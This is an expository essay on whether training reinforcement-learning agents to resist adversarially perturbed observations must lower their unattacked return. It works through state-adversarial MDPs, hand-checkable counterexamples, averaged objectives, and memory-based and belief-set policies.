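# Whether robustness to state perturbations must cost nominal return in reinforcement learning

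## The problem and the three questions inside it

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns to choose actions by trying them and collecting numerical rewards. A trained agent acts on sensor readings, which can be wrong. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a car that plans its route from GPS coordinates. If the car doesn't allow for errors in the coordinates, it may drive into a wall. Zhang, Chen and colleagues also trained an ordinary deep Q-network (a neural network that estimates the value of each action) on the video game Pong, where it scored +21, the best possible result. When an attacker could shift each pixel by at most 1/255 of its range, the network scored −21, the worst possible.

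Researchers have since found ways to train agents that are harder to mislead. These agents often get less reward than ordinary ones when nobody interferes, and researchers disagree about whether this is unavoidable.

### States, policies and returns

The standard model of the undisturbed problem is the Markov decision process (MDP). At each step the world is in a state $s$, the agent takes an action $a$ and receives a reward $r(s,a)$, and the world moves to a next state $s'$ with probability $P(s'\mid s,a)$. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action. A policy $\pi$ gives the probability $\pi(a\mid s)$ of taking action $a$ in state $s$, and a deterministic policy puts all the probability on one action in each state. A discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 makes later rewards count for less by multiplying a reward $t$ steps ahead by $\gamma^t$. With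 $\gamma=0.99$, a reward of 1 at every step, forever, adds up to 100.

The value function $V^\pi$ gives the expected discounted reward from a state under policy $\pi$, and the action-value function $Q^\pi$ gives the same quantity when the agent first takes a particular action and follows $\pi$ from then on:

$$V^\pi(s)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t r(s_t,a_t)\,\Big|\,s_0=s\Big],\qquad Q^\pi(s,a)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t r(s_t,a_t)\,\Big|\,s_0=s,\,a_0=a\Big].$$

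Write $Q^*(s,a)$ for the highest action-value that any policy attains. The Bellman optimality equation ties each of these values to the ones that can follow it:

$$Q^*(s,a)=r(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,\max_{a'}Q^*(s',a').$$

The value of an action is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of acting optimally afterwards. An agent that knew $Q^*$ could take the action with the largest $Q^*$ in each state. This Bellman-optimal policy maximises $V^\pi(s)$ from every state at once, so the agent never has to give up value in one state to gain it in another. Ordinary MDPs always have such a policy, but the disturbed problem may not.

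The nominal return $J(\pi)$ is the average of $V^\pi(s)$ over the agent's possible starting states. Some papers call it the natural return.

### An adversary who falsifies the observation

Zhang and colleagues model the threat as a state-adversarial Markov decision process (SA-MDP). When the true state is $s$, an adversary $\nu$ shows the agent the observation $\nu(s)$, and the agent draws its action from $\pi(\cdot\mid\nu(s))$. Reward and transition still depend on the true $s$. In the car example, the adversary changes the GPS reading but not the car's position. The adversary must choose $\nu(s)$ from a perturbation set $B(s)$, because an unrestricted adversary can make the problem trivial. In experiments, $B(s)$ usually contains every point that differs from $s$ by at most $\varepsilon$ in each coordinate.

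This adversary changes only what the agent observes, whereas the adversary in a robust MDP changes the transition probabilities and the adversary in work on action robustness changes the action itself. In a partially observable MDP, the usual model of imperfect sensors, observation errors follow fixed probabilities, but in an SA-MDP the adversary chooses the errors that most harm the agent's policy. The harm can accumulate, because a wrong action leads to a new state in which the next false observation may do more damage. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists this compounding along trajectories as a recurring difference from attacks in supervised learning, where a model only labels inputs.

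For a fixed policy $\pi$, the strongest adversary $\nu^*(\pi)$ is the one that minimises the agent's value. Zhang and colleagues prove that it exists by giving the adversary an MDP of its own, in which its actions are the false observations in $B(s)$ and its reward is the agent's reward with the sign reversed. An ordinary MDP has a deterministic solution that is best from every state, so one adversary is the most harmful from every state. Writing $\pi\circ\nu$ for the policy as the adversary distorts it, the worst-case value is

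$$V_{\mathrm{wc}}^{\pi}(s)=\min_{\nu}V^{\pi\circ\nu}(s)=\min_{\hat s\in B(s)}\sum_a\pi(a\mid\hat s)\Big[r(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'\sim P(\cdot\mid s,a)}V_{\mathrm{wc}}^{\pi}(s')\Big].$$

The policy takes the false state $\hat s$ as input, while the reward and the transition depend on the true state $s$. The worst-case return $J_{\mathrm{wc}}(\pi)$ is the average of $V_{\mathrm{wc}}^\pi$ over starting states.

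Evaluating a given policy is thus no harder in principle than solving an MDP. Choosing a policy is harder because the agent must respond to an observation the same way in every true state from which the adversary can produce it, and the best action may differ between those states.

An optimal robust policy (ORP) is a policy $\pi^\dagger$ whose worst-case value is at least that of any other policy, from every state:

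$$V_{\mathrm{wc}}^{\pi^\dagger}(s)\;\ge\;V_{\mathrm{wc}}^{\pi}(s)\qquad\text{for every state } s \text{ and every policy } \pi.$$

Each side of the inequality has its own adversary, the strongest one against that policy.

With neural networks, experimenters can rarely compute the minimum over adversaries exactly, so they run a number of attacks and report the lowest return. Apart from sampling error, no attack can push the return below the true minimum, so published worst-case returns tend to be too high. The size of the overestimate depends on how much effort went into the attacks. Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026), in *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling*, tested each agent against 2,328 learned attackers, where earlier work had typically used 30 to 200. They found that the attacker settings that did the most damage to one training method's agents were often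 ineffective against another's, so an agent can look robust merely because nobody tuned an attacker to it.

### What robustness could cost

Let $\Pi_{\mathrm{wc}}$ be the set of policies with the highest attainable worst-case return. The nominal cost of robustness is then

$$C=\max_{\pi}J(\pi)\;-\;\max_{\pi\in\Pi_{\mathrm{wc}}}J(\pi).$$

The second maximum is needed because several policies may do equally well under attack while some have a lower nominal return than others, and that difference is not due to robustness. $C$ is never negative, and it is zero exactly when some policy attains both the best nominal return and the best worst-case return. Since both returns are averages over starting states, $C$ also makes sense when no single policy is best from every state.

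Suppose the car makes one decision and is equally likely to be beside an opening or a wall. Turning gives a reward of 10 at the opening and −100 at the wall, while continuing straight on a longer road gives 6 in either place. The adversary can make either place look like the other.

| Policy | Nominal return | Worst-case return | Loss to the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turn whenever the reading shows the opening (Bellman-optimal) | 8 | −47 | 55 |
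| Turn on half of those occasions | 7 | −20.5 | 27.5 |
| Always carry straight on | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Always turn | −45 | −45 | 0 |

Carrying straight on has the best worst-case return, and the nominal cost is 8 − 6 = 2.

The last column and $C$ are different quantities, though both are sometimes called robustness. The last column compares one policy with and without an attack, while $C$ compares two policies that are not under attack. A policy that always turns loses nothing to the adversary because it ignores the reading, but it drives badly. In *Observational Robustness and Invariances in Reinforcement Learning via Lexicographic Objectives*, Jarne Ornia, Romao and colleagues (2022) measure robustness by the loss of return under observation noise and prove that every constant policy is maximally robust by this measure, whatever the task. They therefore first require that $J^*-J(\pi)$, the shortfall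 from the best nominal return $J^*$, stay within a chosen tolerance, and then look for the most robust policy among those that remain. This shortfall is the published quantity closest to $C$.

Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026), in *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning*, reverse the priorities by maximising $J(\pi)$ subject to a floor on the worst case, $J_{\mathrm{wc}}(\pi)\ge d$. Raising $d$ moves the car from the first row of the table through the second to the third, and the total nominal loss is $C$ when $d$ reaches the highest floor that any policy can meet. Most existing methods use a fixed penalty weight instead of a floor. Andam and colleagues describe that weight as controlling the balance between nominal performance and robustness, so the working assumption in the field in 2026 is still that the two trade off.

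### Three questions that authors often run together

Does an ORP exist? If so, is it the Bellman-optimal policy, and can training find it? Answering one of these questions does not settle the others, but papers move between them quickly. For example, *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Q-learning with Bellman Infinity-error* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) moves within a sentence from the uncertain existence of an ORP to "a potential conflict between robustness and optimal policy".

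The existence question is whether one policy can give the best guarantee in every state. The car with one decision has no ORP because always turning guarantees 10 beside the opening, always going straight guarantees 6 beside the wall, and no policy guarantees both. The nominal cost can still be zero without an ORP. If the car always starts beside the wall, going straight earns 6, the most it could earn with or without an attack, so $C=0$.

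Whether an ORP coincides with the Bellman-optimal policy is a question about conflict between performance with and without an attack, and an ORP can exist even if the two policies differ. In a variant of the example, the drive continues after the first decision, with $\gamma=0.9$, and the car is beside a wall at every later step whatever it does. Turning there incurs a penalty of 100 each time and does not end the drive. Any tendency to turn now exposes the car to a long run of collisions, so always going straight has the best worst-case value from both places and is an ORP. Its value from the opening is 60. With accurate readings, though, the car could take the opening first and go straight afterwards, for a value of 64, so the ORP gives up 4 in nominal return. Proving that an ORP exists therefore does not show that robustness leaves nominal return unchanged. That requires a proof that the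 ORP is the Bellman-optimal policy, or at least that it earns the same nominal return.

Whether training can find the policy is a question about algorithms. The first two questions range over all policies, including ones that no training run has ever reached, while an experiment compares two agents that training did reach. Let $\pi_{\mathrm{std}}$ be an agent from ordinary training, $\pi_{\mathrm{rob}}$ an agent from robust training, and $\pi_R$ the policy in $\Pi_{\mathrm{wc}}$ with the highest nominal return. Then

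$$J(\pi_{\mathrm{std}})-J(\pi_{\mathrm{rob}})=C+\big[J(\pi_R)-J(\pi_{\mathrm{rob}})\big]-\big[J^*-J(\pi_{\mathrm{std}})\big].$$

The left side is what an experimenter measures. The first bracket is how far the robustly trained agent falls short of the best robust policy in nominal return, and the second is how far the ordinary agent falls short of the best possible policy. A drop in return after robust training may come entirely from the first bracket, with $C$ equal to zero. A rise in return is just as easy to misread. Zhang and colleagues found that their robust training raised return without any attack in several environments. Since $C$ cannot be negative, ordinary training must have fallen short of the best possible return in those environments.

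### The main works in order

The idea of a trade-off is older than the SA-MDP. Xu and Mannor (2006) studied it for MDPs with uncertain parameters. For uncertain rewards, they proposed a way to compute every policy whose worst-case performance can't be improved without lowering nominal performance. False observations are a different threat, discussed mainly in four papers.

In 2020 Zhang and colleagues claimed that a state-adversarial Markov decision process (SA-MDP) does not always have an optimal robust policy (ORP). They proposed a training penalty to keep the agent's choice of action steady across $B(s)$, the set of perturbed states the agent may observe when the true state is $s$.

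Li and colleagues replied in 2024 that an optimal robust policy (ORP) does exist, and is the same as the Bellman-optimal policy, if no permitted perturbation turns a state into one with different optimal actions.

In February 2025, Li, Zhang and colleagues built that condition into the model in *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning with Infinity Measurement Error*, calling the result the intrinsic SA-MDP (ISA-MDP). They claimed that ordinary training produces fragile agents in both value-based and policy-based methods because it minimises an average error, while robustness requires controlling the largest error.

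In *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization* (December 2025), Li, Lv and colleagues accepted that the two optima coincide in the ISA-MDP. But they claimed that training against the strongest adversary tends to stop at policies that are robust and have lower nominal return.

Haoran Li is the first author of the last three papers, and the December paper relies on the earlier two for the claim that the optima coincide, so their agreement on that point is not independent confirmation.

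## Counterexamples in which no policy is best in every state

The case for a trade-off starts from a theorem in Zhang and colleagues' 2020 paper that a state-adversarial MDP (SA-MDP) need not have an optimal robust policy (ORP). The proof is a three-state environment small enough to check by hand. The theorem's implications for nominal return are less obvious and take further examples to see.

### The worst case for a fixed policy

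Against a fixed policy $\pi$, the strongest adversary solves an MDP of its own, with the agent's rewards reversed in sign. In that MDP, showing $\hat s$ when the true state is $s$ moves the world to $s'$ with probability

$$\hat P(s'\mid s,\hat s)=\sum_a \pi(a\mid\hat s)\,P(s'\mid s,a).$$

Formally, the adversary may pick any state as its false observation, including states outside $B(s)$. The proof assigns those states a reward so low that picking one even once leaves the adversary worse off than the weakest permitted attack would. If the agent's rewards lie between 0 and 1 and $\gamma=0.99$, any reward below −100 is low enough. The best policy in this MDP therefore only picks states inside $B(s)$.

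Zhang and colleagues assume that the adversary follows a fixed, deterministic rule that depends only on the current state. This doesn't weaken the adversary against a fixed policy, because it then faces an ordinary MDP, where neither memory nor randomness raises the best attainable return.

The construction also gives an algorithm for computing the worst case. The algorithm starts with a value of zero for every state and sweeps through the states repeatedly. At each state, it computes the expected reward plus the discounted value of what follows under every permitted false observation, and keeps the lowest result. Each sweep multiplies the largest remaining error by at most $\gamma$, so the values converge to the true worst case.

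None of this applies to the agent, which must respond to an observation in the same way in every true state that can produce it. The counterexample depends on this constraint.

### The three-state environment

The counterexample has states $S_1$, $S_2$ and $S_3$ and two actions. "Stay" leaves the agent where it is, and "move" takes it round the loop from $S_1$ to $S_2$ to $S_3$ and back to $S_1$. Moving out of $S_1$ earns 1, staying in $S_2$ or $S_3$ earns 1, and everything else earns 0. The discount factor is 0.99, and the adversary can make any state look like any other. (The transition table that Zhang and colleagues print in their appendix has "stay" carrying the agent out of $S_2$ and $S_3$, which doesn't fit the values they report. The rules given here reproduce those values.)

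The best policy with accurate observations is to leave $S_1$ and to stay in $S_2$ or $S_3$. It earns 1 at every step, so its value is 100 from every state. The adversary can reduce that value to 0. When the agent is in $S_1$, the adversary shows it $S_2$, and the agent stays for no reward. When the agent is in $S_2$ or $S_3$, the adversary shows it $S_1$, and the agent moves, also for no reward, until it is stuck in $S_1$.

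| Policy | Worst-case value from $S_1$ | From $S_2$ | From $S_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bellman-optimal | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always stay | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Always move | 33.67 | 33.00 | 33.33 |
| Toss a fair coin in every state | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Stay nine times in ten, whatever the observation | 60.7 | 65.9 | 63.4 |

Zhang and colleagues give the first four rows, and the last follows from the same equations. Six of the eight deterministic policies stay on some observations and move on others. Each of these has value 0 from every state, because the adversary can always supply the observation that triggers the wrong action. The other two policies are "always stay" and "always move".

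Neither of those two is at least as good as the coin from every state, which proves the paper's theorem about randomisation: in an SA-MDP, unlike in an ordinary MDP, there can be a stochastic policy that no deterministic policy matches from every state. The theorem is weaker than it sounds, because "always stay" is still worth twice as much as the coin from $S_2$ and from $S_3$, although Zhang and colleagues write that all eight deterministic policies are "no better than" the coin. If the three starting states are equally likely, "always stay" averages 66.7 and the coin averages 50. Randomising helps here only if the agent also needs a decent guarantee from $S_1$.

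The proof that no ORP exists uses the same numbers. An ORP would have to match the 100 that "always stay" guarantees from $S_2$ and $S_3$. Since no step earns more than 1, a value of 100 requires a reward at every step, and from those two states only staying achieves that. So the policy must stay when it observes $S_2$ or $S_3$, and also when it observes $S_1$, because the adversary can show $S_1$ in place of the other two. This leaves only "always stay", which is not an ORP because it is worth 0 from $S_1$, where the coin is worth 50.

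The theorem covers stationary Markovian policies, which apply the same rule at every step and look only at the current observation. Zhang and colleagues took it as a sign that the usual definition of optimality is "probably not suitable" for SA-MDPs. They suggested trying other definitions or policies that use the history of observations, as later authors did.

They accurately describe the conflict as "a trade-off between the value of states". Every number in the proof is a worst-case value. The agent has to choose between a good guarantee from $S_1$ and a good guarantee from $S_2$ and $S_3$, and neither the theorem nor its proof involves nominal return. Yet the result has come to be read as evidence of a conflict between robustness and nominal return. Li et al. (2024) give it as the reason later methods seek a compromise between robust and optimal policies, whether by adding penalties or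 by training against an adversary.

### What the reviewers made of it, and an older result

Zhang and colleagues' paper appeared at NeurIPS, which publishes its reviews. None of the four reviewers disputed the non-existence result, and the meta-review records their agreement that the work was strong and potentially high-impact. Their complaints were mostly about presentation. One couldn't find a proof of the randomisation theorem. Another wanted the negative results explained in plain English with an example, and the published paper does include the three-state environment in its main text. The reviews are worth little as a check on the mathematics, since one reviewer admitted not reading the proofs very thoroughly, but that hardly matters for an example this small.

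One reviewer found the need for randomisation "not particularly surprising", because the agent and the adversary are playing a zero-sum game, in which one side's gain is the other's loss and unpredictability often helps. This explains the coin but not the missing ORP, because in a zero-sum game where both players see the true state, each has a single strategy that is best from every state. In an SA-MDP, an ORP can fail to exist because the agent can't see the true state. A second remark concerned Zhang and colleagues' penalty on changes of action within $B(s)$, which they derive from a bound on the damage an attack can do. The reviewer asked about tasks where a good policy has to change sharply between neighbouring states, and suspected that the method would "substantially harm natural performance" there. The two existence theorems don't answer this question of whether robustness must reduce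 nominal return.

The difficulty can arise without an adversary. In 1994 Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan, in *Learning Without State-Estimation in Partially Observable Markovian Decision Processes*, studied agents whose sensors give the same reading in different states. One of their examples has two states and a single reading. In each state, one action earns $k$ and moves the agent to the other state, while the other action loses $k$ and leaves the agent where it is. The action that earns $k$ in one state loses $k$ in the other. An agent that can tell the states apart can earn $k$ at every step, but one that can't, and that always takes the same action, earns $k$ at most once and loses $k$ at every step after that. Choosing each action with equal probability brings the average to zero. The gap to the fully informed agent grows without limit as $k$ grows. In another of their examples, no stationary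 policy is best for every observation, because making one action more likely at the only decision point raises the value of one observation and lowers the value of another.

The sensors in their problem are poor, but the adversary in an SA-MDP can put an agent with perfect sensors in the same position. If some observation $o$ belongs to $B(s)$ for every state $s$, the adversary can show $o$ at every step, and an agent with policy $\pi$ will behave like a blind policy that always draws its action from $\pi(\cdot\mid o)$. From any state, the worst-case value of $\pi$ is therefore no higher than the value of that blind policy, so the agent can restrict its search for guarantees to policies that ignore their observations. The three-state environment and the two that follow all have such an observation.

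### Two confusable states

A smaller example also considers nominal return. At each step the state is A or B with equal probability, whatever happened before. Action L earns 1 in A, action R earns 1 in B, and the other two combinations earn 0. The discount factor is 0.9, and the adversary can show the agent either state as the other.

The Bellman-optimal policy takes L in A and R in B. It earns 1 at every step, so its nominal return is 10. An adversary that always swaps the two observations makes the policy take the wrong action at every step, so its worst-case return is 0.

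The adversary cannot affect a policy that always takes L. Starting from A, this policy earns 1 immediately and an average of 0.5 per step afterwards, for a discounted return of $1+0.5\,(0.9+0.9^2+\cdots)=5.5$. Starting from B, its return is 4.5. Always taking R gives 4.5 from A and 5.5 from B. An ORP would have to guarantee 5.5 from both states.

To see that no policy does, let $p_A$ and $p_B$ be the probabilities of taking L on observing A and B, and let $d=|p_A-p_B|$ measure how far the agent relies on its observation. In A the adversary shows whichever observation makes L less likely, and in B it shows the one that makes L more likely. The worst-case values are then

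$$V_{\mathrm{wc}}(A)=\min(p_A,p_B)+4.5\,(1-d),\qquad V_{\mathrm{wc}}(B)=1-\max(p_A,p_B)+4.5\,(1-d).$$

A value of 5.5 from A requires $p_A=p_B=1$, and a value of 5.5 from B requires $p_A=p_B=0$. So there is no ORP.

The cost is easy to compute as well. Take A and B as equally likely starting states, and consider the policies that are at least as ready to take L on observing A as on observing B. Averaging over the two starts gives

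$$J=5\,(1+d),\qquad J_{\mathrm{wc}}=5\,(1-d).$$

The two returns add up to 10, so each unit of nominal return above 5 lowers the worst-case return by one unit. The highest worst-case return is 5, which the agent reaches only at $d=0$, when it ignores its observation. Every such policy also has a nominal return of 5, so maximizing the worst-case return lowers the nominal return from its maximum of 10 to 5.

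### Existence and cost can come apart

In that example a missing ORP and a heavy cost occur together. As with the car, changing the rewards and the transitions separates them.

Suppose every episode now passes through A and then B, whichever action the agent takes, and ends after the action in B. In A, L earns 1 and R earns 0.9. In B, L earns −10 and R earns 0. The adversary can still show either state as the other, and $\gamma$ is still 0.9. With accurate observations, the best policy takes L in A and R in B, for a return of 1 from A. Under attack, the same policy takes R in A and L in B, for a return of $0.9-0.9\times10=-8.1$.

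Always taking R is worth 0.9 from A and 0 from B, whatever the adversary does. To check that no policy guarantees more from either state, let $m$ be the larger of the agent's two probabilities of taking L. In B, the adversary shows the observation for which the agent takes L with probability $m$, so the value from B is $-10m$. From A, the agent gains at most $0.1m$ by sometimes taking L and loses $9m$ in B, so its worst-case value is at most $0.9-8.9m$. The value from B and the bound from A are both highest at $m=0$, so always taking R is the only ORP. It earns 0.9 from A, while the nominal optimum is 1.

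Robustness can lose any share of the nominal return from A, depending on the reward for R there. If R earns $x$ in A instead of 0.9, with $x$ between 0 and 1, always-R is still an ORP and the loss from A is $1-x$. The loss is zero at $x=1$ and the entire nominal return at $x=0$, even though the environment has an ORP.

Zhang and colleagues' three-state environment has no ORP, but how much nominal return a robust agent loses there depends on where it starts. An agent that always starts in $S_2$ can stay there and earn 100 with or without an adversary, so it loses nothing. An agent that always starts in $S_1$ gets its best guarantee, about 60.7, by staying with probability of about 0.9 regardless of what it observes, and it loses about 39 of the 100 it could otherwise earn.

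| Environment | Starting state | Is there an ORP? | Best nominal return | Best nominal return among policies optimal in the worst case | Nominal cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three states | $S_2$ or $S_3$ | No | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Three states | Any, equally likely | No | 100 | 66.7 | 33.3 |
| Three states | $S_1$ | No | 100 | 60.7 | 39.3 |
| A or B at random | Either, equally likely | No | 10 | 5 | 5 |
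| A then B, R earns 0.9 in A | A | Yes | 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| A then B, R earns 1 in A | A | Yes | 1 | 1 | 0 |

### How far a counterexample reaches

The examples with A and B show that robustness to false observations can require a lower nominal return, so any proof that it doesn't must assume something that these environments violate. The examples are not evidence that a reduction is typical, or that it is large where it occurs, because it is equally easy to construct an environment where robustness halves the nominal return and one where it has no effect on it.

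These environments also favour the adversary. Zhang and colleagues intend $B(s)$ to contain states near $s$, such as those within a sensor's margin of error, but in their counterexample it contains every state. This leaves open how much of the result holds when the perturbations are small.

Even when no policy is best in every state, robustness may not reduce nominal return. Suppose the state is a position drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 at every step. Action L earns 1 to the left of 0.5 and action R earns 1 to the right of it, the discount factor is 0.9, and the adversary can shift the observed position by at most 0.01. The Bellman-optimal policy switches from L to R at 0.5 and has a nominal return of 10. The adversary can fool it only within 0.01 of the midpoint, which happens on 2% of steps, so its worst-case return is 9.8.

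No policy has a higher one. For any position up to 0.02 to the left of the midpoint, the adversary can produce the same reading there and at the position exactly 0.02 further right. Whatever the agent does on that reading, its expected losses at the two positions add up to at least one unit of reward. The Bellman-optimal policy loses no more than that, so robustness requires no loss of nominal return. There is still no ORP. An agent starting at 0.495 gets its best guarantee by switching at 0.51, and an agent starting at 0.505 by switching at 0.49. One policy can't do both, because either position can give a reading of 0.5, where the two switching points require different actions.

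Robustness again lowers nominal return when one kind of mistake is worse than the other. If taking L to the right of the midpoint gives a reward of −10 instead of 0, an attack reduces the Bellman-optimal policy's return to 8.8, and the agent does better in the worst case by switching at 0.49. It then forgoes the reward between 0.49 and 0.5, which lowers its nominal return by 1%, from 10 to 9.9. That figure depends on positions being drawn afresh at each step, so that a mistake at one step doesn't affect the next. Where mistakes lead to worse states, the loss from a narrow band of uncertain readings can be much larger.

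Li and colleagues accept the counterexample but dispute how widely it applies. They wrote in 2024, and repeated in 2025, that only a few states lack an ORP and that in complicated tasks these states have measure close to zero, meaning that they fill almost none of the state space. The wording is loose, since an ORP is one policy that serves all states and a single state can't lack one. With finitely many states and actions, some policy always gives the best guarantee from any given state, but there may be no single policy that does so for all of them. The states they have in mind are those near a decision boundary, from which a permitted perturbation reaches a state with different optimal actions.

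On that reading, the example with positions supports them, since only 2% of its states lie that close to the midpoint. But a small share of the states can account for a large share of the return. A controller that keeps a pole upright by pushing left or right spends nearly all its time near the point where the better push switches between left and right. An agent that comes near a boundary only once in an episode can still lose more there than it earns everywhere else, as when it takes L in B and receives −10.

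## Proofs with averaged objectives, memory or noisy sensors

An optimal robust policy (ORP) must give the best guarantee from every state, and the proof that some environments lack one covers only policies that respond to the current observation. Many agents face neither restriction. For example, a delivery robot that always leaves from the same depot needs a guarantee only from there, and it can remember what it has done since leaving. If the objective averages over starting states, an optimal policy exists again, but it may still have a lower nominal return. Memory can remove the loss of nominal return altogether. Control theorists usually make the agent's task harder by assuming that its sensor is noisy even without an adversary, and robustness then lowers nominal return in problems where it otherwise would not.

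### Averaging over starting states

Han, Su and colleagues (2022), in *What is the Solution for State-Adversarial Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning?*, study several agents that share one reward, each with its own adversary. With a single agent, their model is the state-adversarial MDP (SA-MDP). Their main example has two agents, two states and a discount factor of 0.99. The agents earn 1 if they choose the same action in state 1 or different actions in state 2, and the next state is then state 2. Otherwise they earn nothing and the next state is state 1. Each adversary can show its agent either state.

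With accurate observations, the agents earn 100 from either state. Under attack, always choosing different actions guarantees 100 from state 2 and nothing from state 1. Always choosing the same action guarantees 50.25 from state 1 and 49.75 from state 2. As in the three-state environment, no policy is best from both states under attack.

Han and colleagues also consider a robust Nash equilibrium, in which no agent and no adversary can do better from any state by changing its policy alone. They argue that a variant of the game has none, because the agents should always match if they start in state 1 and always differ if they start in state 2. But the variant does have one, though a poor one, in which both agents toss fair coins. They then match half the time even if one of them changes its policy, and the adversaries can't alter that either. The general claim that a robust Nash equilibrium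 may not exist is still true, and the environment that is A or B at random shows it with a single agent. If the agent's probability of taking L depends on what it observes, the adversary's best reply is to mislead it, and the agent would then gain by reversing its responses. If the probability doesn't depend on the observation, taking L more often raises the value from A and taking it less often raises the value from B, so the agent can always improve on one of the two.

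Their remedy is to maximise the average guarantee, weighting each starting state by its probability. This average is the worst-case return $J_{\mathrm{wc}}$. Han and colleagues prove that some policy attains the maximum if there are finitely many states and actions. The expected reward at step $t$ is a polynomial in the probabilities that make up the agents' and adversaries' policies, so it varies continuously with them. After discounting, its absolute value is at most $\gamma^t$ times the largest absolute reward, so the infinite sum converges at the same rate for every policy and is continuous too. The adversaries' policies form a closed and bounded set, so the minimum over them is also continuous. The agents' policies form such a set as well, so this minimum attains its maximum over them. By the same reasoning, one of the maximising policies has the highest nominal return, so $C$ is well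 defined in every finite environment.

The agents must also share their reward. If each had its own, the adversaries would have different aims and would be playing a game among themselves, so there might be no single worst attack to average over. The finiteness condition is harder to meet in practice. In Han and colleagues' own experiments, the agents move about a plane, so the states are continuous and the theorem doesn't apply.

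Existence says nothing about cost, as their game shows. As in the earlier examples, the agents lose no guarantee by ignoring their observations, which here means matching with some fixed probability $q$. From state 1, such a pair earns

$$\frac{q}{(1-\gamma)(1-\gamma+2\gamma q)},$$

which is highest at $q=1$. If both starting states are equally likely, the average comes to exactly 50 for every $q$. Agents whose probability of matching varies with what they observe guarantee less.

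| Starting state | Best nominal return | Best average guarantee | Nominal cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always state 2 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Always state 1 | 100 | 50.25 | 49.75 |
| Either, equally likely | 100 | 50 | 50 |

Averaging therefore gives the problem a solution in every row, and in two of them the solution gives up about half the nominal return.

### What an agent can remember

The 2020 theorem left open whether policies that use past observations would do better. Zhang, Chen and colleagues took up this question in *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (2021) by holding the adversary fixed. If the adversary shows $\hat s$ in state $s$ with a fixed probability $\nu(\hat s\mid s)$, the agent in effect has a faulty sensor with known error rates. Its problem is then a partially observable MDP, in which the best policy generally depends on the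 whole history, since earlier observations and actions are evidence about the current state.

Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with a small grid containing a target and several traps. The adversary can report any of the four neighbouring squares instead of the true one, and it repeatedly leads the ordinary optimal policy into a trap. They then gave this adversary's error rates to a solver for partially observable problems, which returned a controller with eight memory states. The controller earned a nearly perfect reward. However, it was computed for this adversary only, and an adversary trained against the controller might reduce its reward further.

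Memory can also give a guarantee against every permitted adversary. Suppose the environment that is A or B at random is changed so that the two states alternate strictly and the agent knows it starts in A. An agent that counts its steps can take L on odd steps and R on even ones. It never uses its observations, so no adversary can affect it, and it earns 10, the best nominal return. A memoryless agent's best guarantee is 5.26, which it gets by always taking L, the right action on every other step. Its nominal return is then also 5.26, so without memory, robustness lowers nominal return by 4.74.

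The same trick works wherever the agent knows its starting state and the transitions involve no chance, because it can plan the best sequence of actions in advance and follow it regardless of what it observes. In the three-state environment, starting from $S_1$, a memoryless agent gives up about 39 of its nominal return of 100 to get the best guarantee, while an agent that moves once and then stays put earns 100 under any attack. In Han and colleagues' game, two agents that start in state 1 can choose the same action once and different actions from then on. Han and colleagues doubt that history would help there, since adversaries that always show state 1 reveal nothing, but this holds only if the agents don't know where they started.

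Robustness again reduces nominal return if the alternation is equally likely to begin in A or B. Counting steps then doesn't tell the agent which half of the cycle it is in, so the best guarantee falls to 5, as does the nominal return of any policy that achieves it. An agent that also sees its own rewards would find out after one step and lose only 0.5.

Memory also doesn't help when the state is A or B at random at every step. An adversary that always swaps the two produces observations with the same statistics as accurate ones, so an agent that remembers only its observations and actions behaves the same way in both cases. Whatever it does after a given observation is right in one case and wrong in the other. Its nominal return and its return under swapping therefore add up to 10. If it is guaranteed a return of 5 under attack, its nominal return can again be at most 5. Whether memory helps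 depends on how much the agent can infer about the present state without relying on observations that the adversary controls.

An adversary can also exploit the policy's memory, for instance by planting a false reading now that does damage later. In *Robustness Analysis of POMDP Policies to Observation Perturbations*, Kraske, Ho and colleagues (2026) study how far a sensor's error rates can drift before a given policy falls below a required value. They prove that if the controller has finitely many memory states, the adversary needs to track only the current one, not the full history. Their algorithm for this case runs in polynomial time. Requiring the drift to be the same at every step weakens the adversary, but their method can then take exponential time.

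### Acting on a set of possible states

Counting steps is a special case of a more general method. Sun and Zheng (2024), in *Belief-Enriched Pessimistic Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations*, have the agent keep a set $M_t$ of the states it could be in. After each action the agent works out which states it could have reached, and it keeps those that could have produced the new reading $\hat s_{t+1}$:

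$$M_{t+1}=\{s' : P(s'\mid s,a_t)>0 \text{ for some } s\in M_t\}\,\cap\,B(\hat s_{t+1}).$$

The intersection uses the fact that these perturbation sets are symmetric: if $s$ can look like $\hat s$, then $\hat s$ can look like $s$. The agent then takes the action whose value is highest in the least favourable state that remains,

$$a_t=\arg\max_a\min_{s\in M_t}Q(s,a).$$

In the alternating example with a known start, $M_t$ always contains one state and the agent takes the right action every time. Pessimism lowers nominal return only when several states remain in $M_t$, as with the car that can't tell an opening from a wall.

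Sun and Zheng prove a limit on the loss for a version without memory, in which the agent allows for every state within $\varepsilon$ of its reading. They assume that rewards and transition probabilities change at most in proportion to the distance between states, with constants $l_r$ and $l_p$, and that no reward exceeds $R_{\max}$. In the long run, the gap between the best unattacked value and the value under attack is then at most

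$$\frac{1+\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\Delta,\qquad \Delta=2\varepsilon\gamma\Big(l_r+l_p|S|\frac{R_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\Big).$$

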